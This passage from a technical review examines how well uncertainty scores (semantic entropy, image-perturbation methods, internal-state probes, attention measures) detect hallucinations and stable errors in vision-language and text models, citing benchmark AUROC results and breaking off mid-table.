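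The pattern holds only on average. If a model hallucinated an object with high probability near the start of a description, this method would not remove it. The study looked at token probabilities and did not ask the models again, so it supports the first premise but does not test the second.

The second premise is nearly true by definition if "uncertain" means the model spreads its probability over several answers. Variation can still go unnoticed if the temperature is low, the samples are few or the grouping program merges different answers.

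The premise fails more seriously if "uncertain" refers to the evidence. A photograph may be ambiguous to a person while the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Sampling shows only how the model divides its probability among answers, so it cannot show that the model should have been less confident given the photograph.

### A limit on scores based on sampled answers

Suppose all right answers are stable, and so is a share s of the wrong ones. A score based only on agreement gives all of these answers the same value, since ten copies of "pouch" agree exactly as much as ten copies of "dog". AUROC counts a tie as half a correct ranking. Even if the score ranks every varied error above every right answer, the result is

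AUROC = (1 − s) × 1 + s × 1/2 = 1 − s/2

If 40% of errors are stable, the AUROC can be at most 0.80. For example, suppose a model gives 80 right answers, all stable, and 20 wrong ones, 8 of them stable. The 12 varied errors form 960 correctly ranked pairs with the right answers. The 8 stable errors form 640 ties, which count as 320, for a total of 1,280 out of 1,600 pairs, or 0.80. Better grouping or a different entropy formula cannot raise this limit, because breaking the ties requires information from outside the sampled answers.

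The limit also affects selective prediction. The strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all 88 stable ones, of which 8 are wrong, a risk of 9.1%. A system with a risk limit of 5% could not use this score.

The limit is lower still if some right answers vary, because a stable error then looks safer than those answers. If a share r of the right answers varies, the AUROC for the stable errors alone is (1 − r)/2, which is worse than chance. With r at 0.2, the overall limit in the example falls from 0.80 to 0.76.

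A small test of text-only models came close to this limit. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and checked each answer against three further samples. For one model, all three samples supported four of its nine errors, which limits the AUROC to 0.78, and the measured value was 0.765. For the other, all three supported two of its eight errors, which limits the AUROC to 0.875, and the measured value was 0.790. Stated confidence reached 0.956 and 0.937 on the same questions, so it reflected useful information that the samples did not show. However, with only eight or nine errors per model, a single error changes these figures noticeably.

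### Confident visual tokens and repeated answers

*Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) directly studies stable errors in VLMs. In one example, a model is shown a picture of a bag and calls it a pouch. Repeated sampling produces only "pouch", so semantic entropy is low. After slight changes to the picture, the model also answers "bag" and "pocket".

To find out when this happens, they measured how confident the model's representation of the image was. A VLM's output layer normally turns the numbers for the latest text token into probabilities for the next word. The researchers applied the same layer to the numbers for each visual token, a technique known as the logit lens. This gives every visual token its own probabilities over the vocabulary. They computed the entropy of each set of probabilities and averaged the results:

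visual entropy = average over visual tokens of −Σ p(k) ln p(k)

Here p(k) is the probability of word k. Low visual entropy means a confident representation, whatever the model's final answer.

The test used VILP, a set of 300 easy images and 600 adversarial ones, whose questions are worded to suggest an answer that the image contradicts. Among the adversarial questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered wrongly, the researchers compared the 20% with the lowest visual entropy to the 20% with the highest. Since all of these answers were wrong, a good error score would be high for both groups, but semantic entropy was high only in the group with high visual entropy. When the visual representation was confident (low visual entropy), the model tended to repeat its wrong answer.

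Adding a little noise to the visually confident images made the models' answers more varied. Semantic entropy rose by an average of 0.163 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.094 for Gemma 3. On VLMs Are Biased, another set of misleading images, it rose by 0.075 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.092 for Gemma 3, but the Gemma 3 increase was not statistically significant. These changes are small. If one answer in ten switches from "pouch" to "bag", the entropy for that image rises from zero to 0.325, so an average increase of 0.163 is about the same as one answer in ten switching on half of the images.

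Huy and colleagues conclude that confident visual representations suppress varied answers. Their results show that confident representations and less varied answers occur together, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed visual entropy alone. The measure is also indirect, because developers usually train the output layer to predict text rather than to label parts of an image. Still, the first premise clearly fails for some VLM errors, and these errors are more common where the model's representation of the image is confident.

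### Does the wording or the image drive the variation?

Some methods reword the question and alter the image at the same time, so it is unclear which change produced a new answer. Huy and colleagues separated the two by pairing every rewording with every altered image. They grouped all the answers by meaning and calculated two figures for each group:

text purity = answers from the most common wording / all answers in the group

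image purity = answers from the most common image version / all answers in the group

Suppose three wordings are each paired with three image versions, giving nine answers. The first wording yields "pouch" for every image, and the other two always yield "bag". The "pouch" group has a text purity of 3/3 and an image purity of 1/3. The "bag" group has a text purity of 3/6 and an image purity of 2/6. Weighted by group size, text purity averages 67% and image purity 33%, which correctly indicates that the wording determined the answer.

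| Model | Text purity | Image purity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 54.3% | 38.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 37.4% | 34.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 47.8% | 40.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 54.1% | 43.4% |

On VILP, wording mattered more than the image for all four models, though only slightly for Gemma 3. The differences between the two purity measures are more informative than their levels, because a group with a single answer has 100% purity on both.

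The comparison depends on how strongly the researchers changed each input, and they deliberately kept the image noise weak. A separate model that turns images and questions into lists of numbers placed the reworded questions about four to five times as far from the originals as it placed the noisy images. Stronger noise might have narrowed the gap in purity. The results show that a high score from a combined method may reflect sensitivity to wording. That sensitivity may still be useful, because a model that changes its answer when someone rephrases the question may well be wrong more often.

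Rewording the question did not reliably improve on plain resampling. On A-OKVQA, a set of image questions that also require general knowledge, a method that rewords only the question beat semantic entropy for Qwen2.5-VL (AUROC 0.731 versus 0.702) but did worse for the other four models in the study.

### Visual Semantic Entropy as an error score

Huy and colleagues' own method, Visual Semantic Entropy (VSE), keeps the question fixed and changes only the image. The VLM first answers with greedy decoding, and this is the answer that the score assesses. The program then makes ten copies of the image, each with different weak noise, and samples one answer per copy at a temperature of 1. It groups the ten answers by meaning and picks the most typical answer in each group. The score is

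VSE = Σ w(j) × w(k) × d(j, k)

where w(j) is the share of answers in group j, d(j, k) is the distance in meaning between the typical answers of groups j and k, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different groups.

Suppose the noisy copies yield seven "pouch", two "bag" and one "pocket". Let the distances be 0.5 between "pouch" and "bag", 0.4 between "pouch" and "pocket", and 0.6 between "bag" and "pocket". VSE is then

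2 × (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.22

If the three answers had nothing in common, so that every distance were 1, VSE would be 0.46. Ordinary semantic entropy is 0.80 in both cases because it ignores how different the groups are. Despite its name, VSE is an average distance, not an entropy. It is zero if all ten answers mean the same, so like other scores based on sampled answers, it misses a wrong answer that doesn't vary. The noise can help only by making such errors vary.

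The study covers 15 of the 25 possible combinations of five models and five datasets. Each cell lists the AUROC of semantic entropy, then that of VSE.

| Model | A-OKVQA | OK-VQA | MM-Vet | VILP | VLMs Are Biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.702 / 0.783 | 0.758 / 0.767 | 0.716 / 0.781 | 0.535 / 0.650 | 0.728 / 0.826 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.732 / 0.778 | 0.703 / 0.715 | 0.722 / 0.778 | 0.660 / 0.665 | 0.700 / 0.776 |
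| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 0.622 / 0.724 | 0.685 / 0.749 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.746 / 0.798 | 0.790 / 0.799 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.775 / 0.792 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

VSE had the highest AUROC of the methods compared in all 15 cases, but its margin varied widely. On VILP, the margin was 0.115 for Qwen2.5-VL but only 0.005 for Gemma 3, although VILP should suit VSE because its images deliberately conflict with what the question suggests. Even for Qwen2.5-VL, the resulting AUROC of 0.650 is weak. A model that answers from the wording of the question is unlikely to change its answer when the image becomes noisier.

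Most of the improvement came from adding noise to the image rather than from the new scoring formula. For Qwen2.5-VL on A-OKVQA, noise raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.702 to 0.761. The new formula without noise reached 0.711, and the full method, which combines the two, reached 0.783. For Gemma 3, semantic entropy with noise reached 0.775, close to the full method's 0.778. Someone who already uses semantic entropy could therefore get most of the benefit by sampling from noisy copies of the image.

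The researchers also checked whether the noise exposes ambiguity in the relevant object or just makes the model unstable. They located the objects mentioned in the questions and answers and added noise only inside or only outside those regions. The AUROC was 0.791 with noise inside the regions, 0.783 with noise across the whole image and 0.752 with noise outside the regions. Disturbing the object worked best, as the theory predicts. But background noise also worked better than semantic entropy without noise, which reached 0.702 for Qwen2.5-VL, so part of the gain does not depend on blurring the evidence.

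Other image changes also worked, and masking small patches gave a slightly higher AUROC than noise (0.793 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.783 for Gemma 3), although these are the best results from several mask sizes. Much stronger noise lowered the AUROC slightly. The researchers compared these settings on A-OKVQA itself, so the results on that dataset may be somewhat optimistic. They also show failures, including wrong answers with low VSE scores. Some wrong answers stay the same under noise, and drawing more samples at the same noise level would catch only those that occasionally change.

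### Self-consistent errors in text-only models

The most detailed studies of repeated errors use text-only models, usually on factual questions, so their figures do not apply directly to VLMs. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) start with a wrong greedy answer and draw 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. They call the error self-consistent if all 15 samples mean the same as the greedy answer. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer other errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' errors.

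A lower sampling temperature increases the number of wrong answers that don't vary. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a wrong answer and 0.1 to the right one, the chance that 15 samples all repeat the wrong answer is 21% at a temperature of 1 and 83% at 0.5.

The table shows how well several methods distinguished the two kinds of error from right answers for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions. One method, a probe, is a small classifier that uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes while processing text. The probe was trained on a different set of questions.

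| Method | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.633 | 0.819 |
| P(true) | 0.625 | 0.763 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.461 | 0.882 |
| Probe of the model's hidden states | 0.729 | 0.908 |
| Same probe plus a probe of a second model | 0.829 | 0.939 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on self-consistent errors, since Tan and colleagues selected them for their lack of variation. The results for methods that do not compare samples are more informative. Those methods were also worse at detecting these errors, but they stayed above chance.

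Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, tried to remove this circularity. They asked four text models each factual question three times and kept those with three wrong answers. They call an error "Ghost" if at least two answers match and "Flickering" if all three differ. Disagreement between answers detected Flickering errors with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 and Ghost errors with an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55. They then kept the same groups but scored the errors by how much the full responses varied in wording or meaning. The AUROC gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and question set.

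Those scores still came from the same responses that had defined the groups. For one model, the researchers therefore collected 18 answers per question, using nine to classify each error and the other nine to score it. When the score measured variation in meaning, the average gap was 0.288 on TriviaQA, 0.078 on HotpotQA and 0.019 on PopQA. Ghost errors seem harder to find, but on some questions most of the apparent difference comes from how the study defined the groups.

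The share of Ghost errors ranged from 16% to 77% and depended heavily on the rule for matching answers. For the model LLaDA on PopQA, it fell from 65% to 20% when the researchers required each answer to imply the other. Anyone using a published share of stable errors in the AUROC formula should therefore check how the study compared answers.

### Certain errors about things the model knows

A stable error may be a false belief that the model learned in training. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) examines errors that such a belief cannot explain, called CHOKE (Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence). An error counts as CHOKE only if a text model answers the question correctly every time, with both greedy decoding and sampling, but gets it wrong in a slightly different context, for example after a child asks for help with a school project. The model's certainty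 in the wrong answer must also exceed a threshold.

The researchers classed answers above a certainty threshold as right and the rest as wrong, choosing the threshold that misclassified the fewest. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still exceeded it. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to more natural prompts, such as ordinary requests for an accurate answer. Across six models, two question sets and three measures of certainty, between 9% and 43% of the hallucinations despite knowledge (wrong answers to questions the model had shown it could answer) were highly certain. These are shares of a small group, because the models gave wrong answers to only about 4% to 14% of such questions.

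In one example from *HACK*, Llama 3.1 8B originally answered correctly that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but switched to "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses. To test whether the models had the knowledge, the researchers shifted the models' hidden states in a direction associated with right answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the models had previously answered correctly, compared with 5% to 7% on questions they had always got wrong.

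These errors are stable in a limited sense. Sampling the same prompt again would mostly repeat the wrong answer, but by definition the model gives the right answer to a plainer version of the question. A change of context could therefore expose them. But *HACK* also found that highly certain errors recur across prompts more often than other hallucinations do. For Mistral, the sets of certain errors under two kinds of prompt overlapped by 41% on average when token probability measured certainty, compared with 14% for random sets of hallucinations of the same size. (The overlap is the number of shared errors divided by the number in either set.)

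*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that more reasoning makes text models' errors more consistent. The most consistent model is also not always the most accurate. In a small test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 gave the most consistent answers, on average, of three Claude models on 48 difficult science questions. Its most frequent answer was right 58% of the time, compared with 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

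### Which of these results apply to VLMs?

The AUROC limit follows from arithmetic and applies to any model. Several studies also show that VLMs repeat errors. Huy and colleagues found low semantic entropy for wrong answers about misleading images. In Augustin and colleagues' tests, two VLMs usually still reported absent objects when the question was reworded. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning removed most of GPT-6.2 Astra's occasional errors but did not correct its answers to the questions it got wrong every time.

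Stable errors can also make up a very high share of wrong clicks. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) had GPT-6.1 locate an item on a screen and found that a second call revealed only 17% of its misses. If the second call confirmed every correct click, this check would have an AUROC of 0.17 + 0.83/2, or about 0.59.

Other claims about VLMs are inferences from text models. Tan and colleagues left out models that process images, so their trend with model size may not hold for errors of perception. A larger VLM may have a better image encoder as well as a larger language model, and a more accurate encoding of the bag could remove a stable error that more factual knowledge would not. CHOKE and *HACK* tested whether models could recall facts. To apply the idea to images, a study would need to show that the VLM could recognise the bag in the same photograph when prompted differently.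 The contradictions that Han and colleagues found between captions and short answers suggest that this happens, but their study did not measure how certain the model was of each error.

### What can a different image recover?

Altering the image can reveal an error if a slightly different version makes another answer more likely. Text models answering from memory cannot use this method because they receive no separate evidence to alter. The best evidence for the method is that adding noise improved results in Huy and colleagues' tests. Byun and colleagues' score for medical images, which compares the original with a slightly altered copy, also improved the ranking on open-ended questions.

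Altering the input and checking whether the answer varies cannot detect errors that do not depend on the altered details. If a model calls every small bag a pouch, it will repeat the mistake when noise is added. Stronger alterations can also make correct answers vary, so a developer would need labelled examples to choose the strength.

### What can internal states recover?

Hidden states contain information about correctness that the sampled answers do not. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested text models on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and it separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.58. Probes of the hidden states had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92.

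Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, use a different internal signal. They add noise to the numbers that represent the question and measure how this changes the gradient, which shows how the model's parameters would have to change to make its answer more probable. They hypothesise that many parts of the network support a well-learned fact, while a memorised error is more fragile. They sampled five answers per question from two text models and kept only the questions with highly consistent answers. On these questions, the method's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. The method can mistake rare facts for errors, because a model may have memorised both in the same fragile way.

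A study of trained confidence points to a limit on this approach. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten text models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the right option. They compared these predictions with accuracy and with output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H/ln M

H is the entropy of the probabilities over the M options. With four options, a model that gives one a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has a consistency of 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right but 0.01 if it is wrong.

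Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, even on topics left out of the training. But on questions unlike the training data, stated confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For one model tested on new medical topics, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model strongly overestimated its accuracy on questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic questions close to the training data, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

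Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect highly consistent errors internally. Tan and colleagues had more encouraging results, with probes that reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors even when trained on a different question set. The results may differ because Tan and colleagues trained their probes specifically to separate self-consistent errors from right answers, so the probes could not rely on consistency as a sign of accuracy. Yax and colleagues trained on all questions, where consistency is a useful shortcut, and asked for a prediction before the model had answered. Neither study involved images.

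The evidence on internal signals is more limited for VLMs. Huy and colleagues used visual entropy to sort errors but did not test it as an error score. They also added noise to the visual tokens instead of the image. On A-OKVQA, this gave AUROCs of 0.785 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.780 for Gemma 3, only 0.002 more than ordinary image noise, which needs no access to the model's internals.

### What can another model recover?

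A second model can help distinguish stable wrong answers from stable right ones if it makes different mistakes. In Tan and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions for which Qwen2.5 14B had a self-consistent error. Whether a wrong answer varies also depends on the model. When Darshan and colleagues asked models for Charles Dickens's final, unfinished novel, one answered *Bleak House* three times, while another gave three different wrong titles.

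Tan and colleagues gave one model's answer to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, rather than relying on a comparison of the two models' answers. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. Even a model with 3 billion parameters raised it to 0.845. The method needs labelled examples and access to the hidden states, which rules out most commercial models.

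Comparing answers works without that access. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines the variation among one text model's answers with the difference in meaning between several models' answers. This combination outperformed scores based on one model alone, but it can underestimate uncertainty if the models learned from similar data and raise false alarms when a question has several correct answers.

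In the clearest comparison for VLMs, by Shi and colleagues, a cheaper second model revealed 61% of GPT-6.1's misses, while another call to GPT-6.1 revealed 17%. However, the second model also flagged more items overall. A disagreement does not show which model is right. If the first model is right about 80 of 100 images and the second disagrees on a quarter of those, the check will produce 20 false alarms.

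VLMs may also share more errors than the 9.6% from the text-only study suggests. In the DASH tests, images that had misled other models also misled one VLM more than half the time, but rarely misled Llama 3.2. A developer should therefore choose the second model by how rarely it repeats the first model's errors on similar images, as well as by its overall accuracy.

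## How well error scores find wrong answers and captions

A score that compares repeated answers cannot distinguish ten copies of "pouch" from ten copies of "dog". Some other error scores use the word probabilities or the model's judgment of its own answer. Others measure how much the answer depends on the image, examine the network's attention and hidden states, or use a second model to search the photograph for a pouch. These scores can in principle detect errors that the model repeats consistently, but they have other weaknesses. Several of the most successful ones depend heavily on how late in a caption a word appears.

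### Short, sentence-length and long answers

Seifi and colleagues compared such scores on twelve open-weight models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They sorted five benchmarks by answer length. Short answers came from ScienceQA, MMMU and MM-Vet, and full-sentence answers came from FSVQA200, a set of 200 questions. Long answers came from LLaVA-Bench and a second run of MM-Vet with an instruction to answer in detail. GPT-4o marked every answer right or wrong, so the test covered all kinds of errors, including omissions, and not only hallucinations.

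Each cell in the table gives the AUROC, then the coverage at a risk limit of 20%. The second column gives the number of times the VLM has to run, including the run that produces the answer.

| Score | VLM runs | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 / 33% | 0.62 / 39% | 0.61 / 14% |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 / 45% | 0.72 / 65% | 0.72 / 36% |
| Highest token entropy, T = 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 / 32% | 0.60 / 19% | 0.56 / 8% |
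| Highest token entropy, T = 1 | 2 | 0.75 / 49% | 0.64 / 47% | 0.57 / 9% |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 / 47% | 0.64 / 44% | 0.72 / 30% |
| Kernel language entropy | 11 | 0.76 / 51% | 0.68 / 56% | 0.74 / 33% |
| Perfect ranking | – | 1 / 78% | 1 / 86% | 1 / 70% |

Kernel language entropy uses the same ten samples as semantic entropy, but it scores each pair of answers instead of sorting the answers into groups. A pair scores 2 if each answer implies the other, 1 if only one implies the other, and 0 if neither does. "A pouch" implies "a bag" but not the reverse, so the pair scores 1, whereas semantic entropy treats the two answers as unrelated. This helped most on MM-Vet's short answers, where the AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Both methods also need a language model to compare the answers, which takes up to 90 comparisons for ten samples. The table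 does not include these comparisons.

On short answers, token entropy at a temperature of 1 found wrong answers nearly as well as kernel language entropy, and it used two runs instead of eleven. Sampling helps little on multiple-choice questions. On ScienceQA, the ten samples per question fell into only 1.4 groups on average, so many of the questions must have tied with a score of zero.

Token entropy did much worse at T = 0.1, the temperature that produced the answers. Smaller values alone would not change the AUROC, so much of the drop probably comes from ties. The researchers computed entropy after top-p sampling, with a threshold of 0.9, had discarded the less likely words. At T = 0.1, "pouch" has a probability of 0.999, so it is the only word left and the entropy is exactly zero. A word with a probability of 0.99 at T = 1 also gets an entropy of zero, so the score can't separate the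 doubtful answer from the safe one. At T = 1, "bag" is kept alongside "pouch", and the entropy is well above zero.

MM-Vet shows the effect of length most clearly because both runs used the same questions. When the models answered in detail, the AUROC of token entropy at T = 1 fell from 0.74 to 0.57, while the AUROC of P(true) rose from 0.63 to 0.73. In a long answer, some word nearly always has several good alternatives, so the highest entropy may reflect only a choice of phrasing. P(true)'s lead on sentences is less certain because it comes from a single set of 200 questions.

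P(true) also improved with model size. Its AUROC across all benchmarks averaged 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters, 0.71 for those with 7 or 8 billion and 0.75 for the largest. Kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. On long answers from the largest models, P(true) scored 0.76 and kernel language entropy 0.72. Seifi and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at detecting their own errors, which mostly restates the result. P(true) probably improves because judging whether "dog" is the right answer requires answering a question about the image, and larger models are better at such questions. Stated confidence remained a poor guide to errors even in larger models. Of the usable confidence figures, 81% were the maximum, whether the answer was right or wrong.

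### How little a system can answer

With a risk limit of 20%, the best scores let a system answer about half of the short questions and a third of the long ones. Part of the shortfall comes from the models' own mistakes. If a share a of the answers is right, even a perfect ranking can cover at most

a / (1 − r)

at a risk limit r, because the system gives every right answer and then adds wrong ones until they make up the share r. The models got 62% of the short answers right, so the ceiling is 0.62/0.8, or 78%. Across the three lengths, the best scores reached between 52% and 76% of the ceiling.

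The average coverage for short answers combines very different results. On ScienceQA, the models were right 84.9% of the time, so a typical system could answer every question without an error score and stay within the error limit. On MMMU, they were right 45.8% of the time. Even a perfect error score would let them answer only 57% of those questions within the limit, and with the actual scores they could answer no more than 20%. Much of coverage reflects accuracy, so it is a poor way to compare error scores across models or benchmarks.

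A deployed system also has to fix its threshold in advance. The researchers chose one threshold per model and score on a small mixed sample from all the benchmarks, then counted how often the decision to flag or accept an answer was correct. On sentences, kernel language entropy was correct 63.7% of the time. Never flagging anything would have been correct 68.7% of the time, which is the models' accuracy. P(true) did slightly better than that, at 71.0%. The best method was to let the model reply "unknown" and flag those replies, which was correct 76.0% of the time.

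These results suggested using token entropy at T = 1 for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. In an optional third run, the model may reply "unknown", in which case the system treats its original answer as an error. With this run, the average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.74 for kernel language entropy. But average coverage was 48% with or without it, so the third run probably caught mostly errors that the system would have rejected anyway.

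### Does the answer depend on the image?

Token entropy can be low even when the model has barely used the photograph. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, tested this on VILP. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AUROC of token entropy was 40.9% lower on the misleading images than on the ordinary ones. Their own score therefore starts from the amount by which the image reduces entropy:

image information = H(answer | question) − H(answer | image, question)

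H is the token entropy averaged over the answer's words. Ahmed and colleagues used the same difference to explain why training lets models ignore images, but here it applies to a single answer.

Removing the whole image also removes background details that may change the entropy for irrelevant reasons. The final method therefore hides only the patches to which the answer's words give the most attention, and compares the entropy before and after:

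VAUQ = H(full image) − α × (H(masked image) − H(full image))

The weight α sets how much the comparison counts. Suppose α is 1 and the answers "dog" and "pouch" both have an entropy of 0.1, so ordinary entropy cannot rank them. If hiding the important patches raises the entropy to 0.9 for "dog" but only to 0.2 for "pouch", the VAUQ scores are −0.7 for "dog" and 0 for "pouch". The higher score marks "pouch" as the riskier answer, although the model would repeat both answers equally reliably.

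Each cell gives the AUROC of semantic entropy, then that of VAUQ.

| Model | VILP | MM-Vet | VisualCoT | CVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.637 / 0.770 | 0.813 / 0.815 | 0.751 / 0.778 | 0.702 / 0.732 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.635 / 0.695 | 0.864 / 0.886 | 0.757 / 0.802 | 0.662 / 0.683 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.520 / 0.641 | 0.601 / 0.783 | 0.533 / 0.680 | 0.509 / 0.698 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.642 / 0.652 | 0.704 / 0.758 | 0.663 / 0.772 | 0.737 / 0.747 |

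VAUQ beat all eight rival scores in 14 of the 16 cases, and VL-Uncertainty won the other two. VAUQ's large margins for Qwen2.5-VL are partly due to the rivals' low results. The VAUQ paper reported 0.601 for semantic entropy with this model on MM-Vet, but Huy and colleagues measured 0.716. Their own Visual Semantic Entropy reached 0.781 there, almost the same as VAUQ. The set-ups differ, but hiding the important patches once, as VAUQ does, may work about as well as sampling answers to ten noisy copies. VAUQ requires access to the model's probabilities and attention weights.

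However, an answer can depend on the image and still be wrong. In a related experiment, *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) hid the patches that had received the most attention when a VLM hallucinated an object, then had the model write its response again. Some of the hallucinated objects disappeared, which points to a visual cause. Others stayed, and the model's attention moved elsewhere in the image. VAUQ should be good at catching hallucinations that remain when the relevant patches are hidden. But if the model mistakes the canvas bag for a pouch because of how it looks, hiding the bag makes the model less certain, so VAUQ gives the wrong answer a lower error score. VAUQ can also give a higher error score to a right answer that anyone could guess from the question alone.

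### Attention to the caption so far

Each object in a caption needs its own score, because a caption may mention a dog that is in the image and a bicycle that isn't. Attention weights are one source of such scores. They set how much a VLM draws on each earlier token when it computes the next word. The weights add up to 1 across a start marker, the image, the instruction and the text already written.

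Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, argue that a model that draws heavily on its own text is guessing from context. Their Prelim Attention Score (PAS) adds up the attention from an object word to all earlier words of the caption, and averages the result over the H attention heads in the network's first layer:

PAS = (1/H) Σ(heads) Σ(earlier words) attention weight

In the caption "A dog sits under a bench with a handbag on it, beside a bird and a bicycle", the score for "dog" includes the attention to one earlier word, and the score for "bicycle" to 16.

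The score needs no extra run of the model. Its AUROC averaged 0.850 across three older VLMs and two image collections, compared with 0.674 for token entropy and 0.803 for the Summed Visual Attention Ratio (SVAR), which instead adds up the attention to the image. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested the score only on whether objects mentioned in image descriptions exist.

Two of their results do not fit the explanation well. First, they measured image dependence more directly by comparing the model's prediction for the actual image with its average prediction for a fixed set of other images. The best version of this test had an average AUROC of 0.822, which was worse than the attention sum. They attribute this to noise in the estimate. Second, attention to the start marker, which contains no information about the image, reached 0.835 on COCO, compared with 0.848 for PAS. A simpler explanation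 for this second result is that more words share the same total attention of 1 as a caption grows, so every kind of attention changes with the length of the text.

### Reading the hidden layers

The logit lens, which Huy and colleagues applied to visual tokens, also works on the instruction. *Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the words "Please describe the image in detail", because the hidden states of these words take in information from the whole image. For one photograph, the visual tokens suggested a bag that was not there, while the instruction tokens suggested people, snow and skis.

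The first part of the score multiplies the highest probability that any instruction token gives to the object word by the similarity between the word's hidden state and those of the best-matching image patches. A misleading patch can therefore no longer produce a high score unless an instruction token also gives the object word a high probability. The second part compares the object word with the instruction tokens that give it the highest probabilities.

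| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B: best rival | LLaVA-1.5-7B: Instruction Lens | Qwen3-VL-8B: best rival | Qwen3-VL-8B: Instruction Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.754 | 0.810 |
| POPE yes-or-no questions | 0.701 | 0.839 | 0.735 | 0.754 |
| CLEVR attributes and relations | 0.519 | 0.623 | 0.730 | 0.777 |

The figures are AUROCs. Computing the score took about 0.1 seconds for LLaVA and 0.6 seconds for Qwen3-VL, compared with 1.9 and 19.6 seconds for generating the answers.

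Shoby, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Causes Hallucination*, look at how the next word takes shape from layer to layer. They began with hallucinated objects that had focused attention and high final confidence. In one caption, a man in a field at night was holding a "bat", and the entropy at the final layer was only 0.299. At earlier layers, the logit lens had shown "rod", "throwing" and "baseball". Their score is

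overthinking = (number of different top words / number of layers) × mean entropy across layers

If a 32-layer model goes through eight top words with a mean entropy of 4, the score is 1. With two top words and the same entropy, the score is 0.25.

A small classifier combines this score with the entropy and attention at every layer. It had an average AUROC of 0.873 on captions from three VLMs, compared with 0.838 for the best competing method. Unlike PAS and the Instruction Lens Score, it needs training on labelled objects, here from 3,600 images, so the figures are not directly comparable.

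The study shows convincingly that final confidence can mislead, but it overstates how uninformative the last layer is. For LLaVA-1.5, a classifier that used only the last layer reached 0.838, compared with 0.897 for all layers. Leaving out the overthinking score gave 0.866. The study also overstates its case that related words at earlier layers cause the hallucination. Its evidence is that the final word is often close in meaning to one of those earlier words, but for LLaVA-1.5 this closeness was 40.6% for hallucinated objects and 41.6% for real ones, so the model arrives at real objects in much the same way.

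Other work also finds that strong attention to the image does not guarantee a correct output. In an example from *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026), attention to the image peaked at the layer where confidence in a wrong "yes" was highest. *HaloProbe* (2026) compared objects at the same position in their captions and found that hallucinated objects often received at least as much image attention as real ones. These findings make the strong benchmark results of attention scores puzzling.

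### Counting words works almost as well

The answer seems to be word position, since hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption, as Zhou and colleagues had already observed. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses the position of the object word as its error score and ignores both the image and the meaning of the caption. They compared it with seven published scores on captions that six VLMs generated for 5,000 COCO images.

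| Score | What it reads | Mean AUROC | Share of the drop due to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the object word | 0.703 | no drop |
| Token entropy | Probabilities of all words at that point | 0.719 | no drop |
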